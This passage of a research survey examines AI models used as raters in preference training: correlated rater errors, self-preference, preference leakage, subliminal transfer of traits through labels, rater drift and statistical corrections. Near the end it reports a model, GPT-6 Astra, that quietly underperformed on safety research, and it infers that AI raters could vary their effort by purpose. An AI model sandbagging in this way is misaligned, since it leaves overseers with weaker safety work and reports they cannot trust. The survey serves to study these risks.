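With shared traps, majority voting can't exceed 80% accuracy, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the trap pairs. The raters' errors are systematic, even though no two raters are identical.

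*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much AI raters' errors overlap, using nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent, apart from some items being harder for all of them, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model.

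A standard formula turns the average correlation φ between raters' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of raters, and φ is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine raters worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of raters would be worth only 2.6. When the nine models chose the better of two chatbot answers, φ was 0.44 and they were worth 2.0 votes. The majority was right on 92.7% of these pairs, and the best single model on 95.5%.

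Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth about twice as many votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. But this comparison favours people, who as a group could never be wrong because the right answer was whatever most of them had said.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than we might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same on a larger scale. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more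 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

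Two raters that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them even if their errors were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

This similarity affects how one model grades another. A rater is likely to accept mistakes that it would make itself, and Kim and colleagues found that models overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine raters in that study gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. Self-preference may therefore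 be part of a broader preference for models that make the same mistakes, and using a different model as the rater won't necessarily remove that preference.

### The same error rate can do different amounts of harm

An AI rater's error rate, like a simulated rater's, doesn't predict how well an agent will learn from its labels. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, as raters for two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Metaworld Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. The rater saw two images and chose the one closer to success. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on labels with the same share of errors placed at random.

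| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: wrong labels | 46% | 7% | 1% |
| Return with the AI rater | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with random errors | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Soccer: wrong labels | 46% | 36% | 30% |
| Return with the AI rater | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Return with random errors | 67 | 362 | 3 |

The smallest model labelled 46% of the CartPole pairs wrongly, which is close to chance. With random errors at that rate, an agent would need about 140 times as many labels as with none, and the comparison agent trained on such labels failed completely. The agent trained on the model's own labels did far better. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's mistakes fell on similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and a pole leaning slightly right. The labels were still right when the difference was large, and the agent learns most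 from those pairs.

The two larger models show the opposite pattern on CartPole, where agents trained on their ratings did worse than agents trained with random errors at the same rate. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. But a few errors in the wrong place could plausibly do more harm than the same number spread evenly.

No agent trained on the AI raters' feedback succeeded at Soccer, and neither did any trained with random errors at the same rates, so the differences between their returns are weak evidence of which errors are worse. Some mistakes were also more serious than confusing two similar images. In one example, the model described the ball as out of view when it was in the goal, and an agent can't learn the task if its rater doesn't recognise success.

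### Do AI raters prefer what people prefer?

Most of the errors above are departures from a known right answer. But for much of what people ask chatbots, the only standard is what people like, which is hard to measure.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, used votes on question-and-answer sites as one measure. They collected 1.17 million answers to nearly 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked each answer only against others to the same question. They then asked language models to write answers for four levels of popularity. To make an answer more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. The answers real users voted for tended to be more emotional and more memorably phrased, with slightly less explicit reasoning.

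The difference was large enough that a program trained on the models' answers could not predict real votes. It ranked other model-written answers almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.95, but on real answers the correlation was −0.07. Language models that rated the real answers directly did little better. Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the votes, while those of DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Llama were at or below zero.

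Votes depend on how many people see an answer and when, as well as on its quality, and a joke may attract more votes than a careful explanation. Disagreeing with the votes therefore doesn't show that AI raters have the wrong preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to compare ordinary AI answers with real human ones. People thought the AI answer was more human-like in only 7% of comparisons, but in 60% they said they would rather like or endorse it than the human one. On this second measure, people and AI models agreed much better than you would expect from the votes.

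A developer who wants to check an AI rater therefore has to decide which human judgement to compare it with. A rater that matches people's choices in side-by-side comparisons may still poorly predict what they respond to on a website, and neither measure shows whether an answer was true or whether it was useful to them later.

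## What can go wrong in training on AI feedback that a simulated human would not reveal?

An AI rater can push a model towards the rater's own style, pass on traits unrelated to the task, and change along with the model during training. A simulated human rarely shows these problems because it is usually a fixed scoring rule with no connection to the model being trained.

The problems are easy to overlook, because AI feedback often works well.

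### The case for AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels about harm. People instead supplied 16 written principles, such as preferring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.

The training had two stages. First, a model that was already helpful answered requests meant to provoke harmful answers, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time, and the team fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers. Next, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them using a randomly chosen principle. The team trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 AI labels, together with 135,296 human labels about helpfulness, and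 used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with AI labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the comparison favours the AI labels. The human labels came from an earlier project that had only asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive refusals. The workers who compared the finished assistants were instead told to prefer an explanation to an evasion. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions.

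The AI rater could also be overconfident in the probabilities it reported, a fault that B-Pref's SimTeacher can't have because it reports only a choice. The AI rater gave a probability for each answer, and these probabilities made much better training labels than plain choices did. But when it reasoned step by step first, it became almost certain of nearly every verdict. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, since without this limit the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.4.

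Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. They trained copies of a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, on labels from people or from the much larger PaLM 2 L, and people judged the results:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels, against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels, against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
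| Trained on AI labels, against trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

In a third task, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The large rater agreed with people on 78% of pairs of summaries, though this counts only pairs where the human labeller was confident. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve the results.

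In AlpacaFarm, human labels produced a slightly better model than labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Developers have since used AI feedback for more than comparing answers. Lambert's textbook describes AI raters that score answers against a written rubric, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

### Good labels or a good teacher?

A rater much stronger than the model it trains can also write better answers, so a developer could skip the labels and train the model to imitate those answers.

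Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many open models had first imitated answers written by GPT-3.5 and then learned from labels supplied by GPT-4, a stronger model. Sharma and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same requests: imitating GPT-3.5 on all of them, imitating GPT-3.5 on a tenth and learning from GPT-4's labels on the rest, and imitating GPT-4 on all of them.

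Training on GPT-4's labels improved most models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every model tested. With Mistral 7B, the labels added 14.4 points using DPO and at most 3.4 using PPO, while imitating GPT-4 added about 20. When GPT-4 wrote the example answers as well as the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Claude gave similar results in both roles.

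This is surprising because GPT-4 also graded the finished models, using the same prompt it had used to produce the labels, which should have favoured the models trained on its labels.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a small simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student improves by learning from correct labels on 500,000 pairs of its own answers. But it almost never writes an answer as good as the teacher's, so training has few such answers to reinforce. A student that imitates the teacher gets a higher average reward.

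They warn against applying this to human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and may prefer answers better than any they would write themselves. Having an AI model write an answer often costs less than having it compare two, since it must read both to compare them.

AI feedback can improve a model even when the rater is no stronger than the model being trained, so a stronger rater can't explain all the gains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, PaLM 2 XS rated summaries for another PaLM 2 XS, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time. In another, the rater and the starting model were exactly the same, and people preferred the trained model's conversation 66% of the time.

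Simulated humans only label answers, so experiments with them can't show whether training on a rater's labels works better than imitating the rater's own answers. To compare the two, researchers would need a simulated rater that also writes answers of known quality, and a baseline model trained to imitate those answers.

### Raters that favour their relatives

AI raters modestly prefer answers from their own model family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that this preference extends to models that have learned from the rater's family.

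They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the resulting students. For each student, Li and colleagues measured

(win rate from the related rater − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers the related rater and the other student's rater. They then averaged the results for the two students. For example, suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. A score of 0 means that the raters agree.

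With Mistral 7B as the student, the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the rater was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the rater's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The effect doesn't appear for every pair of raters. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1% with one student and 1.7% with the other.

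Much of the preference seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The raters recognised their students' answers no better than chance, so asking a rater whether an answer looks familiar won't reveal the problem. A small classifier, however, could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

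The scores above come from students that imitated whole answers. When students started from human-written examples and learned only from the large models' preference labels, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is the closest to ordinary AI feedback, and it is hard to call all of the 5.2% bias. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels should get higher ratings from GPT-4o than a model trained on Gemini's labels, because it was trained to match GPT-4o's preferences. The score also doesn't use human judgements, so it shows that two raters disagree but not which one is wrong.

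Li and colleagues measured only how raters grade finished models. If a rater related to the model supplied the reward, training would probably strengthen the style they share, just as rewarding length leads a model to pad its answers. The risk would be especially high for a model that had already learned to imitate the rater's family of models.

A simulation could imitate part of this preference with a fixed style bonus. But the strength of the preference depends on where the student's earlier training came from, so the experiment would also need students with different origins. The simulated rater could then give a bonus for features typical of one origin, while the true reward ignored them. This could change the ranking of methods, because a method that begins by imitating the rater's family would look better than it is.

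### Traits that travel through labels

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything except numbers and train a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than before.

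The teacher in that experiment wrote every number the student learned from, whereas a rater only chooses between answers that the student wrote. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices are enough. Their student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list. A second copy of the same model scored each continuation c:

score(c) = log P(c, told to love cats) − log P(c, with a neutral instruction)

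The score is high if the instruction to love cats makes that list of numbers more likely. The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The researchers then trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed. The table shows how much each student's preference for the animal changed after DPO, compared with a student trained on labels from a neutral rater:

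| Animal | Original labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The labels clearly shifted the preference for cats and lions, but hardly the one for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the rater's original preference for pandas may have been weaker.

Subtracting the neutral score isolates the hidden preference, but a developer would have no reason to subtract it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) left this step out. Its students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward was the probability the rater assigned to each list. In most tests the rater was the student's own original model with a favourite animal added, and each student was paired with an otherwise identical student whose rater preferred a different animal. The student picked up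 the rater's preference in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, rater, type of list and pair of animals.

Kim and Choi's explanation is that some lists happen to be linked to the animal inside the student, so training that makes those lists more likely also makes the animal's name more likely. The trait passes on when the rater scores those lists highly. Raters tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal shifted the rater's preference towards larger or smaller numbers. In two settings, when the researchers removed only the difference between the twin raters' scores from the reward, the students still learned to write the lists, but the animal preference no longer passed on.

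The effects were small. The largest of the 17 changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18% between twins, and very few students changed the animal they named. The team also tried raters that liked rude or harsh answers. Both traits passed to one of the two student models but shifted its implied choices by at most one percentage point. In some settings, the student moved away from the rater's preference.

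#### How fragile is the effect?

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the rater came from another model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. These raters also scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but the lists they favoured weren't the ones that influenced this student.

Nief and colleagues argue that the original effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In one setting, a student named a wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Those students learned from a teacher's text, so the results don't show whether labels have the same weakness.

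The raters in both label experiments reported probabilities for lists of numbers or words, whereas most AI raters read two answers and write a verdict. Magistrali and colleagues briefly tried raters that write verdicts. When the rater was only instructed to love the animal, the effect went in the wrong direction for all three animals. Raters fine-tuned to prefer the animal passed on that preference to some extent for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

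Hidden traits may spread more widely through ordinary text than through random numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that picks pairs from a preference dataset according to how much a secret instruction strengthens a model's preference for the chosen answer. Training on the selected pairs increases the trait even in students built on different models, possibly because ordinary answers contain faint hints of it that random numbers lack.

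A test against a true reward would miss all this. No continuation of a random list is better than another, so none of the cat-loving rater's choices would count as errors. To show the effect, a simulated rater would need preferences among equally good answers that match connections inside the student, and it would be hard to write such a rule by hand. A more practical experiment would give a known trait to a model related to the student, train the student on that model's feedback about something else, and then check the student for the trait.

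### Raters that change during training

Even if the rater stays the same, the reward model can become outdated. It usually learns from labels on the starting model's answers, but as training goes on, it has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers can collect new labels and retrain it, or have the rater score every answer during training.

Lee and colleagues trained a model directly on the rater's scores for each answer, from 1 to 10, without a reward model. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with the same rater through a reward model. In the conversation experiment, the rater was a frozen copy of the starting model, so the model was in a sense grading itself, but by a standard that stayed the same as it trained.

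If the developer updates the rater along with the model, the rater's standard can change too. The model in the earlier example pads 10% of its answers. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of padding by exp(b), where b is how much the rater favours padded answers. For a frozen rater, b stays at 0.5. For an updated rater, b is five times the current share of padded answers, so it starts at 0.5 and rises as padding becomes more familiar to the rater.

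| Round | Padded answers with a frozen rater | Padded answers with an updated rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 23% | 28% |
| 3 | 33% | 62% |
| 4 | 45% | 97% |

The two raters start with the same bias, and one round of training does not reveal how they differ. The multiplier of five is invented. The feedback could also help, because a rater that learned from increasingly accurate answers might recognise mistakes that a frozen copy would miss.

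Repeated training doesn't always strengthen a hidden preference. Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with the same rater but a changed student. When students imitated the preferred lists, the effect grew for all three animals. With DPO, it shrank for all three, from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats.

A simulated rater could show this kind of drift if it had two scoring rules. The experimenter would update one after each round, using the model's latest answers, and keep the other fixed as the true reward. This would be simple to program, but to make it realistic, the experimenter would need to know how closely a real model's judgements follow its own training. Developers could measure this by saving the rater after each round and using every saved version to label the same pairs of answers.

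### Raters weaker than the model they judge

AlpacaFarm relied on a rater stronger than the model being trained, but the developer of the strongest model has no such rater. Bai and colleagues say that AI supervision of very capable systems may work if the supervisor becomes more capable along with the system and keeps to the intended goals.

A less accurate rater doesn't always produce a much worse model. When Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the rater of summaries, the rater's agreement with people fell from 78% to 63%. Yet people preferred the model trained with the smaller rater to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the larger rater, a difference that was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that many of the smaller rater's errors cancelled out. Smaller raters had a stronger position bias, but the team removed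 much of it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The strong models usually performed better than their supervisors, but Burns and colleagues cautioned that the kind of error in the labels may matter. Their strong models may not have been able to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will probably be able to predict human mistakes well, and so may learn to imitate them more easily. The same concern applies to an AI rater whose errors follow a pattern the stronger model can recognise.

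A weak rater can also become less accurate without changing at all, as people did in Wen and colleagues' study. Suppose it chooses correctly on 90% of pairs whose flaws it can see, but on only 30% of pairs with a subtle flaw, because the flawed answer sounds more convincing. As the model improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and more of the remaining flaws are subtle:

| Share of pairs with a subtle flaw | Rater's accuracy |
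|---|---|
| 20% | 78% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 42% |

A developer who measured the rater's accuracy only before training would find 78% and miss the decline. To show the decline, a simulated rater would need a limit on what it can check, such as the two tests per program that Wen and colleagues' simulated rater ran. The experimenter could then train models of increasing ability against the same limit.

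A rater may also perform below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. It is reasonable to infer that an AI rater's effort could also depend on what it is rating or what the labels are for. To reproduce this, a simulated rater would need an error rate that varied with the subject or purpose of the task. A developer who checked such a rater only on ordinary questions would overestimate its accuracy on the questions where it performed worse.

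## How much human evidence does a simulated result need?

How much human evidence a simulated result needs depends on the claim. Having three people label the same 100 pairs is often enough to show whether an AI model's labels could replace a person's. Finding out which of two trained models people prefer takes about 780 comparisons if one would win 55% of the time. To show that a simulation ranks training methods correctly, researchers also have to retrain models with each method on human labels, which usually costs much more than the comparisons.

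A small human study is most useful if it could prove the simulation wrong. Researchers should therefore write down in advance what the simulation predicts and which human result would contradict it.

| Claim | Smallest useful human study | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater labels pairs as a person would | Three people label the same 100 pairs | Replacing a person with the rater clearly lowers agreement |
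| Method X beats method Y | Train both on human labels, then have people compare the two models | People prefer Y's model |
| X wins 60% of comparisons with Y | The same study, with enough comparisons for a narrow margin of error | The margin of error excludes 60% |
| Quality falls after 1,000 steps | Train on human labels, then have people compare versions saved before and after that point | People prefer the later version |

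Having people compare models trained on simulated labels is cheaper, but it doesn't test the ranking claim. In AlpacaFarm, PPO won far fewer human comparisons after training on the standard simulated labels than after training on human labels.

### How many comparisons?

Suppose we want to tell a win rate of p from an even 50%. The number of comparisons needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

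The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For p = 0.55, n is about 780.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

AlpacaFarm's rank correlation of 0.98 depended partly on models that were far apart in quality, which a few dozen comparisons would have separated. A budget for human ratings is better spent on the two close models that a developer has to choose between.

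Testing X directly against Y also takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against a reference model, the method AlpacaFarm used. If X wins 55% against the reference and Y wins 50%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that X wins 55% against Y, so 780 direct comparisons are enough. Going through the reference takes about 1,560 comparisons for each model, four times as many in total.

These figures assume independent comparisons. If each person judges m pairs and that person's judgements have a correlation of r with one another, the number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 pairs per person and a correlation of 0.05, 780 becomes about 1,520.

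More raters can't make up for too few training runs. If each method's win rate typically varies by 3 points between runs, the difference between one run of X and one run of Y varies by about 4 points, however many people judge them.

The human comparisons themselves are affordable. Dubois and colleagues estimated that crowdworkers cost roughly 30 cents per comparison, about 50 times as much as their simulated raters. At that price, the 805 comparisons they used to evaluate one model cost about $240, and the 10,000 labelled pairs they used for training would cost about $3,000. Methods that learn from a fixed set of labels can share the same labels, but a method that requests labels during training, like the one Metcalf and colleagues tested, needs its own.

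### Can an AI model replace a human rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for this. At least three people label 50 to 100 items, and the AI model labels the same items. The researcher then leaves out each person in turn:

1. On each item, compare how well the model and the left-out person agree with the remaining people.
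2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the model's share is no higher than the person's share minus ε. This is an allowance for the model's lower cost: 0.1 if the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts.
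4. Correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model does better than a crowdworker on 15 of 100 pairs, worse on 10, and equally well on 75. The model then does at least as well as the crowdworker on 90% of pairs, and the crowdworker does at least as well as the model on 85%. The model's lead of 0.05 is only one standard error, so it isn't significant. Adding the allowance of 0.1 raises the lead to three standard errors, and the model counts as beating this person. A pass therefore means only that the model isn't much worse than a person.

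Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed the test on nine of them. None passed on MT-Bench, which is the dataset most like preference training because experts compare two chatbot conversations. GPT-4o failed there even though it matched the majority label on 68% of items, slightly above the 66% agreement between two experts. These models are old, and the test is hard to pass when people disagree, because there is no stable majority for the model to match.

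#### When different people label each item

The alternative annotator test needs people who each label many of the same items, which is rare in preference datasets. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone, and measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement.

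1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item. Make a second, mixed panel by replacing one of them with the AI model's label.
3. Calculate the agreement in the human panels, R(human), and in the mixed panels, R(mixed).
4. Calculate R(mixed) − R(human) + 0.1 × (1 − R(human)).
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the result is above zero at least 95% of the time.

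The null hypothesis is that replacing a person lowers agreement by more than the margin in step 4. If human agreement is 0.4, the margin is 0.06, so the mixed panels' agreement has to be reliably above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated raters so they could control whether the model was more accurate than the people. Simulated people and models gave random labels between 10% and 50% of the time. With 100 items, 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people passed the test, and with 200 items, 98% passed. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed, even when people and models tended to make the same mistakes. The test still outperformed earlier tests when each simulated person had a personal bias.

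They then tried 18 AI models on 20 real datasets. With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One image dataset had known correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test can't detect errors that the AI model shares with people. If both favour padded answers, adding the model's label raises agreement and the model passes. When human agreement was below 0.1, even a model that labelled at random could pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs are below that threshold, perhaps partly because some labels don't reflect a settled preference.

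A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all raters were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

Both tests are better suited to AI feedback than to simulation, because a model scores well by matching what people have in common. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt did that well and was still the worse simulation, probably because it was too consistent. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that also fails models that raise agreement too much. It would be a better check of a simulation, though it still wouldn't show whether the simulation ranks training methods correctly.

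### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A developer can also keep a biased AI rater and use a small human sample to estimate its bias. If a choice counts as 1 for X and 0 for Y, then

corrected win rate = AI win rate on many pairs + average of (human choice − AI choice) on a few pairs

Suppose an AI rater compares X and Y on 10,000 pairs and prefers X on 62% of them. On another 400 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, the AI rater prefers X on 61% and people prefer it on 53%. The AI rater is 8 points too favourable to X, so the corrected win rate is 54%.

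| Estimate | Win rate of X | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels alone | 62% | ±1.0 |
| Human labels alone | 53% | ±4.9 |
| Corrected, if the AI rater and people disagree on 20% of pairs | 54% | ±4.4 |
| Corrected, if they disagree on 10% of pairs | 54% | ±3.1 |

The AI labels alone give a precise but wrong answer. The correction helps more when the AI rater and people disagree less often. If they disagree 20% of the time, the corrected estimate from 400 human labels is about as precise as one from 490 human labels alone. At 10% disagreement, it is about as precise as one from 970.

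*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related correction for an AI judge that accepts or rejects single answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the answers that people label good and 30% of those they label bad. If it accepts 66% of X's answers, the true share of good answers is (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 60%.

Using the same correction for two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose Z's bad answers are more persuasive than X's, and the judge accepts 60% of them. If half of Z's answers are good, the judge accepts 75% of them overall, and correcting with the error rates measured on X gives an estimate of 75% good answers. Z then appears to beat X by 15 points when it is actually 10 points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data and warns that the wrong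 result can look very certain. The safest approach is to collect human labels on answers from every model in the comparison.

The human labels may contain errors too. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction, in which experts review a random part of the human sample. In the paper's main simulations, an automated classifier labels 50,000 items, two people label about a tenth of them, and an expert reviews up to a quarter of that tenth. The expert labels are used to correct the human labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. When the human labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert labels. The method requires researchers to choose the items at random with known probabilities, and it assumes the expert labels are correct.

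#### The same correction in training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO. Training minimises a loss, which is high when the model disagrees with the labels. Their method, DB-DPO, uses

corrected loss = AI-label loss on many pairs − average of w × (AI-label loss − human-label loss) on a few pairs

The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers, since the human-labelled ones may come from another model. The method assumes that both sets use the same mix of prompts, that the human-labelled answers cover the kinds of answers in the AI-labelled set, and that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Xia and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the method needs fewer human labels when the AI rater agrees with people more often.

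They tested the method with trusted labels for 20% of the data. These are the resulting models' win rates:

| Task | Bias added to the AI rater | Uncorrected mixture of labels | DB-DPO | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Favours the first answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Conversation | Favours text it would write itself | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

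The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap, but the experiments used no new human labels. The trusted labels came from a sentiment model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks. The same models graded the results. Xia and colleagues also added the biases themselves, so the experiments show that the method can partly correct known biases, bringing results closer to a simulated human's preferences. Each result comes from one training run.

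*ABC-Align* accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. With few human labels, the estimate of the AI rater's bias may be so noisy that applying it in full does more harm than good. In the win-rate example, we could apply only a fraction a of the correction. With very many AI labels, the best fraction is

a = bias² / (bias² + squared standard error of the estimated bias)

With a bias of 8 points and a standard error of 2.2, we would apply 93% of the correction (a = 0.93). With a bias of 2 points and the same standard error, we would apply 45%. The true bias is unknown, so the method adjusts a during training. It assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs come from the same source.

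In its hardest reward-model test, only 1% of pairs kept their original labels. The method reached 77% accuracy, against 70% for a correction that avoids bias and 64% for the original labels alone. The original labels came from an existing preference dataset, and the "AI" labels were copies of them with 20% reversed at random. Random reversals are the error that B-Pref's Mistake rater makes, and they leave out the systematic biases that make a correction necessary.

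A smaller test used real reward models as AI raters, and the method again came first. But it also gained 5 points over the original labels alone when the AI rater was an untrained model that agreed with the dataset only half the time. Such a rater's labels should carry almost no useful information, so some of the method's advantage may come from something other than better use of AI labels.

### Checks that need few or no new human labels

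#### Grading with a different simulator

Researchers can grade a trained model with a rater that played no part in its training. Xia and colleagues did this for DIPO, their second method. When Haiku graded the summaries, DIPO won 69.8% of comparisons and its uncorrected counterpart won 65.6%. The gain disappeared when a GPT model not used in training graded them, with DIPO at 67.0% and its counterpart at 67.7%. With trusted labels for 30% of the data instead of 20%, DIPO was 5 points worse than its counterpart when GPT graded the summaries.

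A gain that disappears under a new rater may depend on the first rater's preferences. But this doesn't show which rater is closer to people, and DIPO's aim was to match Haiku. A gain that survives might still not appear with people, because AI raters share errors. In Suh and colleagues' study, a second simulated user confirmed a gain that people did not see.

#### Changing the error model

Researchers can also repeat a simulation with different rates and kinds of rater error to see whether the ranking of methods changes. The kinds should include random slips, a preference for longer responses, mistakes on close pairs, fatigue, and differences in taste between groups. Keeping the overall error rate the same shows whether the kind of error matters. Testing four methods with five kinds of error, with five runs of each combination, would take 100 training runs but no human labels.

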